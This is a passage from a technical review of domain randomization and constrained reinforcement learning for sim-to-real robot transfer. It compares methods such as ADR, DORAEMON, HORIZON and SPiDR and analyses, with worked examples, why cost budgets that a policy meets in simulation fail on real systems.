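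These tests set no separate limit on unsafe behaviour. During training, each success earns a reward of 5 and dropping the object subtracts 20, so four successes cancel out a drop. In a test at the edge of a range, an episode with 30 successes followed by a drop scores 30, with no deduction for the drop. *DR2L* (2021), which applies the same edge tests to simulated driving, also includes collisions in the reward.

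Some later schemes adjust the ranges together, without checking which parameter is causing the remaining failures. In *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) widen all ranges on a fixed schedule once a robot arm's success rate passes a threshold. *LUCID* (2026), which trains robot hands, gives each simulated copy a difficulty level that rises after a success and falls after a failure. The average level across all copies sets the width of every adaptive range.

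### Spreading the distribution as far as success allows

ADR moves one edge at a time and uses only the episodes run at that edge to decide. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, consider this wasteful. Their method, DORAEMON, adjusts the distributions of all parameters together, using episodes that training has already produced. It looks for a policy $\pi$ and a randomization distribution $\mu$ that solve

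$$\max_{\pi,\,\mu}\; H(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[\text{success}\big]\ge\alpha,\qquad H(\mu)=-\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[\log\mu(\xi)\big].$$

$H$ is the *entropy*, which grows as the distribution spreads out. In a bounded search space, it is highest when every value is equally likely. The engineer defines what counts as a success, such as pushing a box to within 3 cm of a target.

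In practice, DORAEMON alternates between training the policy and changing the distribution. With the current policy $\pi_i$ and distribution $\mu_i$, it chooses the next distribution by solving

$$\max_{\mu'}\; H(\mu')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\xi\sim\mu'}\big[\text{success of }\pi_i\big]\ge\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu'\,\|\,\mu_i)\le\epsilon.$$

The second constraint limits the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much the new distribution differs from the old one, so that the physics never changes abruptly.

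DORAEMON estimates the success rate under a new distribution by reweighting past episodes. Suppose 80 of 100 episodes had moderate friction and a 90% success rate, and the other 20 had low friction and a 40% success rate. The overall rate is 80%. If a new distribution doubles the probability of low friction, each low-friction episode counts twice and each moderate-friction episode counts 0.75 times, which gives an estimate of 70%. If the success rate under the current distribution falls below $\alpha$, DORAEMON first looks for a nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate, usually one with easier physics.

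Tiboni and colleagues used $\alpha=0.5$ in all their main experiments because stricter values kept the distribution narrower and the policies generalized less well. In the friction example, this threshold would eventually allow 80% of episodes to have low friction, even though the policy fails in most of them. As a safety requirement, the threshold would be a chance constraint that tolerates failure in half of all episodes. One reason to set it so loosely is that some parameter values may make the task impossible for any policy. In a toy problem, a cart has to hold its position on a frictionless slope, but its motor is too weak for steep slopes. The policies learned to handle every feasible slope, but with a low $\alpha$ the final distribution also included many infeasible ones.

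In a hardware test, a robot arm pushed a box with an unknown centre of mass, using policies trained with 17 randomized parameters. DORAEMON's policies succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, compared with 8 for ADR and none for policies trained on the full range from the start. LSDR, an older method that fits its training distribution to a given reference range, succeeded in 14, and a difference of four is small for 30 attempts.

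### Committing to a wider range or rolling back

A policy that trains on physics it cannot handle may get worse at everything, and narrowing the range afterwards does not undo the damage. Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, therefore save a checkpoint, a copy of the policy and its training state, before each attempt to widen a range. They train four-legged robots and divide the physics into seven groups: actuation (motor properties), mass, disturbances such as pushes, contact (mainly friction), inertia, centre of mass and initial state. Each phase of training works as follows:

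1. Choose a group and propose a wider range for it. Leave the other groups at their last accepted ranges.
2. Train the policy on the proposed range.
3. Check that episodes there last at least 85% of their maximum length on average, and that the error in following speed commands is at most 0.5.
4. Return to the ranges of the last checkpoint. Check that the tracking error there has risen by at most 5% and the return has fallen by at most 5%.
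5. If the policy passes both checks, accept the wider range and save a new checkpoint. Otherwise restore the old checkpoint and try a smaller increase, or a different group.

After a failure, the next attempt sets the limit 40% of the way from the last accepted limit to the failed one. If the policy can handle bodies up to 1.5 times the normal mass but fails at 2.5 times, the next attempt uses a limit of 1.9 times.

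Bai and colleagues tested the policies in simulation with each of the seven groups shifted beyond its realistic range, and then with all seven shifted together. The table gives success rates for all seven together and for three of the groups alone.

| Training | Actuation | Disturbance | Contact | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HORIZON, widening four groups | 69.3% | 68.0% | 94.5% | 36.8% |
| HORIZON, widening all seven | 63.4% | 62.9% | 98.5% | 28.1% |
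| Automatic domain randomization | 50.0% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 14.7% |

The four groups are actuation, mass, disturbance and centre of mass. Widening only these gave better results on the combined test than widening all seven. Bai and colleagues suggest that widening the other three used up training time and reduced the share of episodes from which the policy could learn to recover. But when only contact, inertia and initial state shifted, the policy trained with all seven widened succeeded in 94.8% of episodes, against 89.7% for the policy trained with four.

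The 14.7% figure is weak evidence against OpenAI's algorithm because Bai and colleagues describe that baseline as adaptive widening but cite *Active Domain Randomization* for it, a different method that learns which values to sample within a given range.

HORIZON measures success and tracking, not whether the robot stays within a cost budget. An episode in the final tests succeeds if it lasts at least 95% of the maximum length with a tracking error of at most 0.4. A robot could meet both conditions even if its joints spent 200 steps in the outer zone, eight times the budget of 25 in the running example.

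### Testing a cost budget instead

No published method appears to widen physical parameter ranges by testing whether the policy stays within a cost budget. The following example illustrates how such a test could work.

Suppose the walking robot has trained on friction between 0.6 and 1.0, with a budget of 25 charged steps per episode. The algorithm runs 50 episodes at a friction of 0.6, and their average cost is 21. The true expected cost could still be above 25 if those episodes were lucky, so the gate uses a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit,

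$$U=\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost, $s$ is the standard deviation across episodes, $n$ is the number of episodes and $t$ is about 1.68 for $n=50$. The range may grow only if $U$ is below 25.

With a standard deviation of 14, the upper limit is about 24.3, and the algorithm lowers the edge of the range. With a standard deviation of 20, the limit is about 25.7, and the edge stays at 0.6. A gate based only on the average would make the same decision in both cases. In the second case, 70 episodes with the same average and standard deviation would bring the limit just below 25.

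The formula is unreliable when rare episodes have very high costs. Suppose 99 episodes in 100 cost about 18, but in the other one the robot falls and its joints stay in the outer zone for all 1,000 steps. The expected cost is about 27.8, which is over budget. But a batch of 50 episodes has a 60% chance of containing no such fall, in which case the batch average would be about 18 and the gate would widen the range.

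Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, holds for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1,000, but it requires far more data. Bringing the margin down to 4 steps takes about 94,000 episodes. At the simulation speed that As and colleagues reported, one test of one edge would take just under half an hour. Six parameters have twelve edges, and each edge may need many tests.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an edge will pass by luck. If the true cost at an edge is exactly 25, each test has about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one pass in 14 independent tests is 51%. An algorithm that keeps testing until it gets a pass will therefore widen ranges too easily. To prevent this, the algorithm could require more confidence with each repetition or confirm every pass with fresh episodes.

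A cost gate can also permanently stop the range from widening. Ordinary constrained training tends to hold the average cost at the budget, so the cost at a difficult edge may never fall clearly below 25. One remedy is to train with a budget of, say, 20 and keep the gate at 25.

The closest published method is safe curriculum generation (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025, *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). It uses one cost threshold for training the policy and another for selecting tasks. A task may enter training only if the policy's predicted cost on it is below the task-selection threshold and its predicted return is above a return threshold. The method then picks the distribution over these tasks that is closest to a target distribution, without moving too far from tasks the policy has already handled. It favours low-cost tasks early in training,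 then high-reward tasks, and finally moves towards the target.

In one of Koprulu and colleagues' test problems, an agent crosses a maze containing hazards, and the tasks differ in where the goal is and how close the agent has to get to it. An earlier method based only on reward placed goals inside the hazards, because those goals were near the start and easy to reach. Their method kept most goals on a route around the hazards.

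Applying the method to friction would take some changes. Its policy observes which task it faces, but a walking robot does not observe the friction. The method is also mainly meant to reduce violations during training, which do no harm in a simulator. Its cost test relies on a learned prediction, and a test used to support a safety claim would also need a confidence limit.

Two other methods share part of the idea. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) estimates two regions of safe states with a stated statistical confidence, one strict and one more lenient. It then trains the policy further from states in the lenient region but outside the strict one. This tests safety, but it expands a set of states rather than a range of physical parameters. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*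 (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) gradually tightens the constraint during training. For the walking robot, that would mean training on the full friction range from the start and lowering the budget from, say, 100 to 25.

### A learnable range may not contain the real system

The main objection to all these schemes is that they widen the range wherever the policy performs well enough. The final range depends on what the policy could learn, and the real system may lie outside it.

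The leaning robot shows how arbitrary the result can be. A fixed gain can meet its budget of 4/3 across any range of motor strengths whose maximum is at most twice its minimum. Starting from a strength of 1, training could end with a range of 0.55 to 1.05 or 0.95 to 1.85, both of which meet this condition, depending on which edge passed its tests first. If the real motor has a strength of 0.7, only the first range contains it. A gain of 1.07, which suits the second range, would give a cost of about 2.3 on the real robot.

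Maximizing entropy does not solve this, because entropy measures the width of the parameter distribution without regard to where the real system is likely to be. If the parameters are independent and uniformly distributed, doubling the range of an unimportant parameter adds as much entropy as doubling the range of friction. An algorithm can therefore keep increasing entropy while the friction range stays too narrow.

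Bai and colleagues set outer limits for each group of parameters and let HORIZON expand the ranges towards them. When it trained on all seven groups, the learnable range reached only 46% of the way to the outer limit for actuation, 55% for disturbances and 43% for the centre of mass. If a real robot's motors had been near the outer limit, the actuation range would have excluded them.

In OpenAI's experiments, the ADR policies trained on wider ranges did better on the real hand. But this trend comes from a few policies, and we can't use it to estimate the probability that a particular robot's parameters lie within a given range.

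The simplest solution is to decide before training which range the policy must cover, using measurements or a range fitted to real data. *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022), which used ADR to train a robot to grasp objects, set fixed outer boundaries for its parameters. If the required range sets these boundaries, the algorithm determines only the order and pace of widening. The coverage assumption then depends on the measurements, and training has succeeded only if every edge reaches its boundary with the gate still passing. If the policy must handle friction as low as 0.4 and training stalls at 0.5, the engineer knows that the policy does not meet the requirement. The owner could then keep the robot off floors with a friction below 0.5, or the engineer could add memory to the policy or fit the robot with better feet.

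Another approach uses data from the real system to decide when to stop widening the range. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) start with a small set of recordings from the target system. They train several reward critics to be accurate on the simulated training data and to give predictions that differ from one another on data from a slightly wider range. They then run the critics on the real recordings. They widen the range and train again if the predictions vary too much, and treat the policy as ready for deployment once the predictions agree. If the predictions never agree, they advise stopping and reconsidering either the randomization or the recordings.

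Their rule addresses the objection because good performance in simulation alone cannot end the process. However, agreement shows only that the recordings resemble the critics' training data. Recordings of slow walking on a dry floor provide little evidence about fast turns on a wet one. Danesh and colleagues state a result that any real parameter value outside the range must change the predicted rewards by at least a minimum amount. This cannot be true in general, since some parameters have no effect on reward. Such a parameter could still affect cost, so for a safety budget the critics would at least have to predict cost as well.

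### Forgetting values inside the range

A value that passed its test early in training can become unsafe later. Suppose the robot averages 20 charged steps at a friction of 0.8 when that is the edge of the range. By the time the edge has moved to 0.4, the policy may have learned a gait that suits slippery floors but raises the average at 0.8 to 30. ADR tests only the current edges, so it would not detect the change.

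Tiboni and colleagues observed this kind of forgetting. When DORAEMON returned to easier physics to restore its success rate, policies sometimes got worse on dynamics they had already handled. On several tasks, including box-pushing, the best policy came from partway through training, before the distribution was widest. They therefore tested the policy repeatedly over the whole search space and kept the best version.

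Forgetting appears to be common in HORIZON's training runs. Bai and colleagues reviewed 1,509 training phases from 65 runs. In 656 phases, the policy passed every check. In another 414, it did well enough on the proposed range but failed the comparison with the checkpoint on the old range, where its return averaged only 78% of the earlier level. So 39% of the phases that would have passed a test on the new range alone failed when the old range was also tested. HORIZON rolls the policy back in these cases.

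For a cost budget, the training process would have to compare each new checkpoint with the budget as well as with the last checkpoint. If it only limited each increase in cost to 5%, a policy that started at 20 charged steps could exceed a budget of 25 after five new checkpoints without failing a comparison.

The choice of training data can also reduce forgetting. *LocoWM* (2026), a method for precise walking, takes 30% of its samples from newly added parts of the range of target speeds and 70% from parts the policy has already mastered. The same split could apply to a range of friction values.

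However a policy was trained, an engineer can freeze it and test it again throughout the range before deployment. OpenAI did something similar to find out how much variation its hand-tuned policy could handle. It ran ADR without updating the policy and let the edges move until they settled. If a cost gate replaced the success thresholds, the same procedure would estimate how far each range could extend before a fixed policy went over budget. The procedure would still need extra tests at values between the edges.

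### Bad combinations

Edge tests also miss dangerous combinations of parameters. When ADR sets friction to the edge of its range, it draws the other parameters from their ranges and averages the results. Suppose the robot carries a random load, and at a friction of 0.6 it averages 15 charged steps with the lightest three quarters of the loads and 39 with the heaviest quarter. The overall average is 21. If the standard deviation is 14, the upper limit is 24.3 and the test passes, as in the earlier example. The range would grow even though a heavily loaded robot on that floor averages 14 steps over budget.

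In HORIZON, the policy trained on all seven groups succeeded in 63% to 99% of episodes when one group shifted, but in only 28.1% when all seven did. If each shift caused failures independently, multiplying the seven single-group success rates would predict about 23%, so the combined risk can be high even without any special interaction between the groups.

DORAEMON varies all parameters together, so its success rate reflects combinations of parameter values, but only in proportion to how often they occur. With six independent parameters, the chance that all of them fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in a million. A policy could fail every time in that region without noticeably lowering the average success rate.

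An engineer can test the corners of the range by setting every parameter to one of its two edges. Six parameters have 64 corners, which is manageable at 50 episodes each, but the 17 parameters in the box-pushing task have 131,072. With that many corners, it is more practical to run a search that moves towards higher cost and add the combinations it finds to training. The worst combination may also lie away from the corners, for example at a joint stiffness in the middle of its range that makes the leg resonate with the robot's stride.

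## Cost violations when the real system lies outside the range

A policy can meet the budget at every value in the randomization range, including the corners, and still exceed it on the real robot when the coverage assumption fails. An engineer who measures too many charged steps on hardware needs to find the cause, because a remedy that fixes one cause can fail to fix another.

### Four situations

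Suppose the walking robot is trained on friction between 0.4 and 1.0, with every other simulator parameter fixed, and then exceeds its cost budget of 25 in a warehouse.

The real floor's friction may be 0.42, a value that is inside the training range but that the simulator rarely sampled. Ordinary training limits only the average cost, so a high cost at 0.42 had little effect on whether the policy met the limit. A worst-case constraint over the range solves this problem, provided that training enforces it at 0.42.

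The real friction may instead be 0.3, which is outside the range, so the constraint doesn't cover it. In the five-floor example, the cost at the slippery end rose by about 430 steps per unit decrease in friction. If a policy has a cost of exactly 25 at 0.4 and its cost keeps rising at that rate, it will have a cost of 68 at 0.3. Extending the range down to 0.3 would cover this case, but it only helps if some policy can meet the budget over the wider range.

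The real system can also lie outside the range because of a parameter that was never randomized. For example, the friction may be a harmless 0.7 while the robot carries a 3 kg box, although every simulated robot walked unloaded. Mathematically, the load is outside its range, because a fixed parameter has a range of zero width, but in practice this is easier to overlook. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that automatic methods adjust only the parameters that someone selected for randomization, so they don't find the problem either.

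Finally, the warehouse may have a soft rubber floor, while the simulator treats every floor as rigid. If no combination of settings reproduces how the feet sink in, the sinking is an unmodelled effect. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), describes domain randomization as varying parameters inside a fixed physics engine, whose assumptions about contact may be wrong. Simulators also often leave out delays and noise in real motors and sensors.

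| Real system | Covered by a worst-case constraint over the range? | What restores coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely sampled value inside the range | Yes | Nothing, since the range already contains it |
| Value beyond the edge | No | A wider range |
| Different value of a parameter that never varied | No | Randomizing that parameter as well |
| Unmodelled effect | No | A simulator that includes the effect |

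It can be hard to tell these situations apart using recorded motion. A robot that responds sluggishly may have a weak motor, a heavy load or a delay in its electronics. *Physical AI* notes that nobody can reliably identify parameters that produce indistinguishable trajectories. This ambiguity can matter for the Go1's budget because recordings cover only some motions. A weak motor and a heavy load might look alike while the robot walks straight ahead and differ when it lands from a step. If two explanations gave the same motion in every situation, they would also give the same joint movements, and the ambiguity wouldn't affect the budget.

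### Beyond the edge, and in parameters that never varied

When Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU in 2023, they also tested domain randomization over the wrong parameter. The five simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged robot and a four-legged robot each walk and run. Each task had a budget of 100 steps that could incur a cost in a 1,000-step episode. A step incurred a cost if the cart was outside a set stretch of its track, if the two-legged robot's joints moved too fast, or if the four-legged robot's joint angles were too large.

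For each robot, the tests varied one physical parameter around its normal value. One randomized version trained with that parameter varied over the middle half of the test range. The other varied a different parameter and kept the tested one at its normal value, so training and testing had only the normal simulator in common.

| Robot | Tested parameter | Test range | Training range, right parameter | Training range, wrong parameter |
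|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Pole length | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.875 to 1.125 | Pole mass, 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Two-legged walker | Torso length | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Friction, 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Four-legged robot | Torso density | 500 to 1,500 | 750 to 1,250 | Friction, 1.0 to 2.0 |

Queeney and Benosman trained each method with five random seeds and ran every resulting policy for ten episodes at each test value. The next table gives the share of tests within budget, and the average cost and reward relative to constrained training in the normal simulator alone.

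| Training | Within budget | Relative cost | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomizing the wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Randomizing the right parameter | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| RAMU | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |

Randomizing the wrong parameter gave almost no protection. Compared with no randomization, it raised the share of safe tests by four percentage points, and the average cost was slightly higher. Queeney and colleagues, who reused the same experimental design in a later paper, reported that on the cart it led to violations at more of the test values than training in a single simulator did. Evidently, training a policy on heavy and light poles does not ensure that it can handle long ones.

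RAMU, which alters the robot's recorded movements instead of a physical parameter, did better without any information about which parameter would change. Queeney and colleagues' own method also alters recorded movements, using a small neural network that learns which change to each next state would raise the predicted cost most. The average change is limited to about 2%. Policies trained this way stayed within budget in 87% of tests and incurred about a third of the cost of policies trained without randomization. These methods still assume something about how reality differs from the simulator, but the assumption is about motion instead of mass or friction.

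Queeney and colleagues also plotted cost and reward against each test value. With the right parameter randomized, reward stayed high both inside and outside the training range, but on the two running tasks the policies did not reliably meet the cost budget outside it. For the walker, that means a torso shorter than 0.2 or longer than 0.4.

The policies did not always violate the constraints as soon as the parameter left the training range. If half the test values were inside the range and the policies were safe at all of them, being safe in 76% of tests overall would mean they were also safe in 52% of tests outside it. If there were any violations inside the range, the percentage of safe tests outside it would be higher.

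This version of domain randomization constrained only the average cost, so violations are possible inside the range too. Queeney and colleagues think the focus on the average is probably why it was less safe than their own method. The 24% of tests over budget may therefore include both values inside the range that training rarely penalized and values outside it. The wrong-parameter result is easier to interpret because every test except the one at the normal value lay outside the training set.

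In 2025, As and colleagues found the same weakness in tests designed to expose it. In five of their six simulated tasks, some parameters stayed fixed in training but varied in the tests. In the cart-pole task, the motor's gear setting varied over the same range in both, but the pole's length varied only in the tests. In a navigation task from Safety Gym, joint damping fell to as little as 60% of its training value and mass rose by up to 5%. Ordinary domain randomization exceeded the cost budget on all five tasks, so full coverage of one parameter did not make up for leaving out another. The tests were deliberately difficult, so their failure rate is not an estimate of how often real robots will fail.

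### A counterexample with three states

Cost violations can occur even when the simulators are accurate. As et al. prove this with a three-state system. It starts in $s_0$, and its first action sends it permanently to either $s_1$ or $s_2$. Each step in $s_1$ has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while steps in $s_2$ have neither.

In every simulator, the two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ lead to $s_1$ with probabilities $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and $\tfrac12$, respectively. In reality, both probabilities are higher by $\varepsilon$. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in $s_1$ from the second step onward costs $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$, so the expected cost of an action is 9 times its probability of reaching $s_1$. As and colleagues set the budget at $9(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)$, which is 5.4 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

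| Action | Chance of $s_1$, every simulator | Cost, every simulator | Chance of $s_1$, reality | Cost, reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| $a_2$ | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Reward equals cost in this system, so training selects the action with the higher cost as long as it fits the budget. That action is $a_1$, which has a cost of exactly 5.4 in simulation but 6.3 in reality. The other action, $a_2$, would have met the budget in reality. Mixing the two doesn't help, because a policy that takes $a_1$ with probability $x$ has a real cost of $5.4+0.9x$.

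A worst-case constraint over these simulators fails in the same way because they all have the same transition probabilities. The highest cost of $a_1$ in the set therefore equals its average cost, and a tail constraint gives the same number. To prevent this, the engineer would have to add a simulator with a higher chance of reaching $s_1$. If the set also contained the real probabilities, the worst-case cost of $a_1$ would be 6.3, and training would choose $a_2$. As and colleagues attribute the failure partly to averaging and partly to the mismatch between simulation and reality, but in this example the mismatch alone is enough to cause it.

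The proof works for any positive $\varepsilon$ up to a quarter, but the violation shrinks with the error. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the budget is 4.59 and the chosen action's real cost is 4.68, an excess of 2%. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the excess is 17%. It would still be 17% with a discount factor of 0.99, although the absolute excess would rise from 0.9 to 9.9. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of compliance based on closeness alone, but it doesn't show that a small modelling error causes a large violation.

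### Effects that no setting reproduces

In an unstable system, a small omission can do much more damage. Take the leaning robot again, with $x'=1.5x+bu$ and the command $u=-kx$, and suppose that the real motor applies each command one step late. The simulator has no setting for delay. The real lean then follows

$$x_{t+1}=1.5\,x_t-bk\,x_{t-1},$$

which settles only if $bk$ is between 0.5 and 1. Without the delay, the limits were 0.5 and 2.5.

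Let the real motor strength be 1, in the middle of a training range from 0.8 to 1.2. To meet the budget of 4/3 at that strength in the simulator, the gain $k$ has to be between 1 and 2. With any such gain, the delayed robot swings and never settles, and at $k = 1.4$ the swings grow by about 18% per step. Widening the range cannot help, because the range would still contain the real motor strength, where meeting the budget requires $k$ to be at least 1.

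As and colleagues studied this in simulation with their race car. They varied a throttle parameter that controls how fast the car can drive, starting with a training range of 0.4 to 0.6 and widening it in steps to 0.3 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.9. They then tested the policies in a more realistic simulator, where even training on the widest range did not bring the cost within budget.

The two simulators differed in structure. Both used a *bicycle model*, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel, but the training version ignored the interaction between tires and ground, while the test version included tire forces and detailed motor dynamics. In the simplest model without tire forces, a car with a 0.3 m wheelbase and its front wheels turned 20 degrees follows a circle with a radius of 0.82 m at any speed. With real tires and a friction coefficient of 0.8, the tightest possible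 circle has a radius of 0.51 m at 2 m/s but 1.15 m at 3 m/s, so the car can't follow the 0.82 m circle at the higher speed.

Changing the throttle makes the simulated car faster or slower, but doesn't make it slide. A policy can therefore learn to pass an obstacle so closely and so fast that the more realistic car would slide into it. The cost of such a collision is especially high because it rises with the car's speed.

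This explanation of the collisions is an inference. As and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to effects missing from the training simulator, but showing how much tire forces matter would require a test that added only those forces. Averaging may also have contributed, since each wider range added slow cars whose low costs could offset the high costs of fast ones. The experiment does show that varying one parameter more widely was not enough on this task. As and colleagues accept that widening the range could improve safety on other problems.

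RAMU also exceeded the cost budget on the race car. On the tasks where only physical parameters differed, its results were comparable to those of As and colleagues' method, which adds a penalty where simulators disagree. RAMU's random changes to the size of each movement may not resemble a slide, in which the car moves in a direction that the training model never produces.

Researchers disagree about how far randomization can deal with unmodelled effects. *Physical AI* argues that neither a narrow nor a wide distribution covers unmodelled contact. *CLASH* (2026), which trains a learned model of collisions, likewise argues that tuning a fixed set of parameters cannot capture some complex effects. But a review, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), counts domain randomization among the methods that can reduce every kind of reality gap. It cites work that compensates for unmodelled effects by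 fitting randomization ranges to real recordings.

Both views are defensible, because an error in one simulator parameter can compensate for a missing effect well enough for the robot to complete its task but not to meet its cost budget. Suppose an engineer trains the leaning robot without delay on motor strengths from 1.5 to 2.5, a range that excludes the real strength of 1. A gain of 0.75 meets the budget everywhere in that range and also keeps the real, delayed robot upright, so the wrong motor strengths have compensated for the missing delay. But the real cost is about 8.6, more than six times the budget of 4/3. No gain could meet that budget with the delay, because the lean reaches 1.5 before the first command takes effect. A robot staying upright is therefore weak evidence that its simulator covers reality closely enough for a cost budget.

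Another option is to improve the simulator. *CLASH* describes earlier work in which neural networks learn the difference between simulated and real motion, and warns that errors in the learned model may hinder training. If the correction works, randomization can cover the uncertainty that remains.

### Why cost can break before reward

Cost and reward differ partly because people judge reward by degree and cost against a threshold. Suppose new physics lowers the walking robot's reward by 10%, from 900 to 810, and raises its cost by 10%, from 25 to 27.5. Most owners would still call the walking good, but the robot is now over its cost budget.

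Constrained training often brings the policy right up to that threshold, which leaves no *slack*, meaning the amount by which its cost is below the limit. Near the training value $\xi_0$ of a single parameter, the cost changes roughly in proportion to a small change $\delta$:

$$C_{\xi_0+\delta}(\pi)\approx d+\delta\,\frac{\partial C_\xi(\pi)}{\partial\xi}\bigg|_{\xi=\xi_0}.$$

If a policy's cost exactly equals its budget, a small change in a simulator parameter puts the policy over budget in one direction and lowers its cost in the other, unless the derivative of cost with respect to that parameter is zero. A policy with slack can stay within budget after a small change in either direction.

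In the leaning robot example, slack in the cost budget can protect against an error in a parameter that was not randomized. For motor strengths from 0.8 to 1.2, gains of 1.25 and 1.5 both meet the budget of 4/3. The lower gain uses the entire budget at a strength of 0.8, while the higher gain's cost never exceeds 1.10 in this range. Suppose the real motor strength is 0.8, but the lean grows by a factor of 1.7 per step instead of the 1.5 used in training. The lower gain then has a cost of 1.96, while the higher gain still meets the budget with a cost of exactly 4/3. However, if the reward favours gentle commands to save the battery, training will choose the lower gain.

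Queeney and colleagues report results consistent with this explanation. Without randomization, policies met the budget 97% of the time in the normal simulator during training, but only 51% of the time in tests with altered physics. The test ranges were centred on the normal values. If cost rose steadily with the parameter, a policy that only just met the budget at the normal value would exceed it on one side of the range and so meet it about half the time, which is close to the observed 51%.

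The match may be a coincidence, since the 51% combines five tasks with different constraints. The 97% also suggests that most policies kept their costs somewhat below the limit, because noisy cost estimates for a policy exactly at the limit would exceed it about half the time. Queeney and Benosman chose the strictness of each cost so that constrained training could match the reward of unconstrained training, or come as close as possible. Using the whole budget may therefore have added little reward. A small but insufficient margin explains the results better than no margin.

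Compliance in the training simulator was also a poor predictor of compliance elsewhere. Queeney and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Lagrangian solver, which kept policies within budget 85% of the time in training but 62% in the tests. Their learned changes to the next state raised the test figure to 92%. With the original solver, the method also had the lowest cost during training, as one would expect if it works partly by creating slack.

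Slack usually reduces reward. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tested several methods under physics not included in training. Baselines that targeted zero violations kept their cost rates low but earned less reward than the paper's own method, which combines a safety term in the training objective with a filter on the robot's actions. The low costs are consistent with slack, although the baselines also differed in other ways.

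Training can also favour policies whose costs the simulator underestimates. Suppose two gaits both incur 30 charged steps on the real robot, but the simulator gives 30 for one and 24 for the other. With a budget of 25, training rejects the first gait and accepts the second only because of the error. As and colleagues warn that a learned policy may often visit states where the simulator underestimates cost. This effect plays no part in the three-state example, where the simulators underestimate the cost of both actions by 0.9. The violation there comes entirely from the chosen action's lack of slack, since the rejected action had 0.9 of slack in simulation, exactly enough to cover the error.

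The proof shows that a policy with no slack can fail under an arbitrarily small mismatch, and the experiments show that costs often exceed the budget in physics outside the training set. The claim that a lack of slack causes most of those violations is an inference. Reward can also fall outside the training set. On As and colleagues' real four-legged robot, ordinary domain randomization lost about as much reward as their safer method, but only ordinary domain randomization exceeded the cost budget. On their real race car, it did worse than the safer method on both reward and cost, because the car was so fast that it often overshot its target.

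## Tightened budgets and penalties for simulator disagreement

The simplest way to give a policy slack is *constraint tightening*, or training it to a smaller budget than the real one. If the walking robot may have 25 charged steps per episode, an engineer can train it to a budget of 20 without changing anything else about training. The real count can then be up to 25% higher than the simulated one before the robot exceeds its limit.

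### How much to tighten, and where it goes wrong

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a standard bound that relates the size of the cut to the accuracy of the simulator. If a step costs at most 1 and the starting states are the same in simulation and reality, it reads

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

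Here $\varepsilon_T$ is the average *total variation distance* between the real and simulated next states, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two systems give to any event. A budget cut is guaranteed to be large enough if it is at least as large as the last term. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cut of 5 covers a total variation distance of only about 0.0005. At 0.01, the last term is 99, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two states are. If both systems are deterministic and place a foot at points a micrometre apart, it is 1, its highest value. The bound therefore rarely helps engineers choose a cut, and they have to rely on judgement or tests instead.

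*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports 100 drone flights in a more detailed simulator than the one used for training. The deepest intrusion into an obstacle grew from an average of 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97.1 mm. The researchers suggest enlarging the obstacles during training by a corresponding margin. A margin of 10 cm would have covered all 100 flights, provided that the policy cut no more deeply into the enlarged obstacles than into the original ones. But the drone would then keep the same extra distance whether it passed an obstacle slowly or at speed.

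A smaller budget also penalizes every step equally, whether the simulator models that step well or badly. In episodes of 1,000 steps, cutting the budget by 5 is equivalent to adding 0.005 to the cost of each step. Suppose the walking robot can learn a smooth gait, which averages 18 charged steps in simulation and 19 in reality, or a bouncing gait, which averages 15 in simulation and 30 in reality. In reality, only the smooth gait meets the budget of 25. No tightened budget can exclude the bouncing gait and still allow the smooth one, because any budget that allows 18 charged steps in simulation also allows 15. A penalty that depended on the motion could add 2 to the smooth gait's simulated cost and 16 to the bouncing gait's. The totals would then be 20 and 31, and only the smooth gait would meet the original budget of 25.

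Severe tightening can also cause problems for the solvers. With a budget of zero, the cost can never be below the budget. A Lagrange multiplier can therefore rise but never fall, and Xu and colleagues' CRPO may use nearly all its updates to lower cost.

### Bounding the real cost

SPiDR (sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization), by As and colleagues, is designed to put the safety margin where the simulator is least reliable. It is based on a bound that measures how far apart the real and simulated next states are, not just whether they differ.

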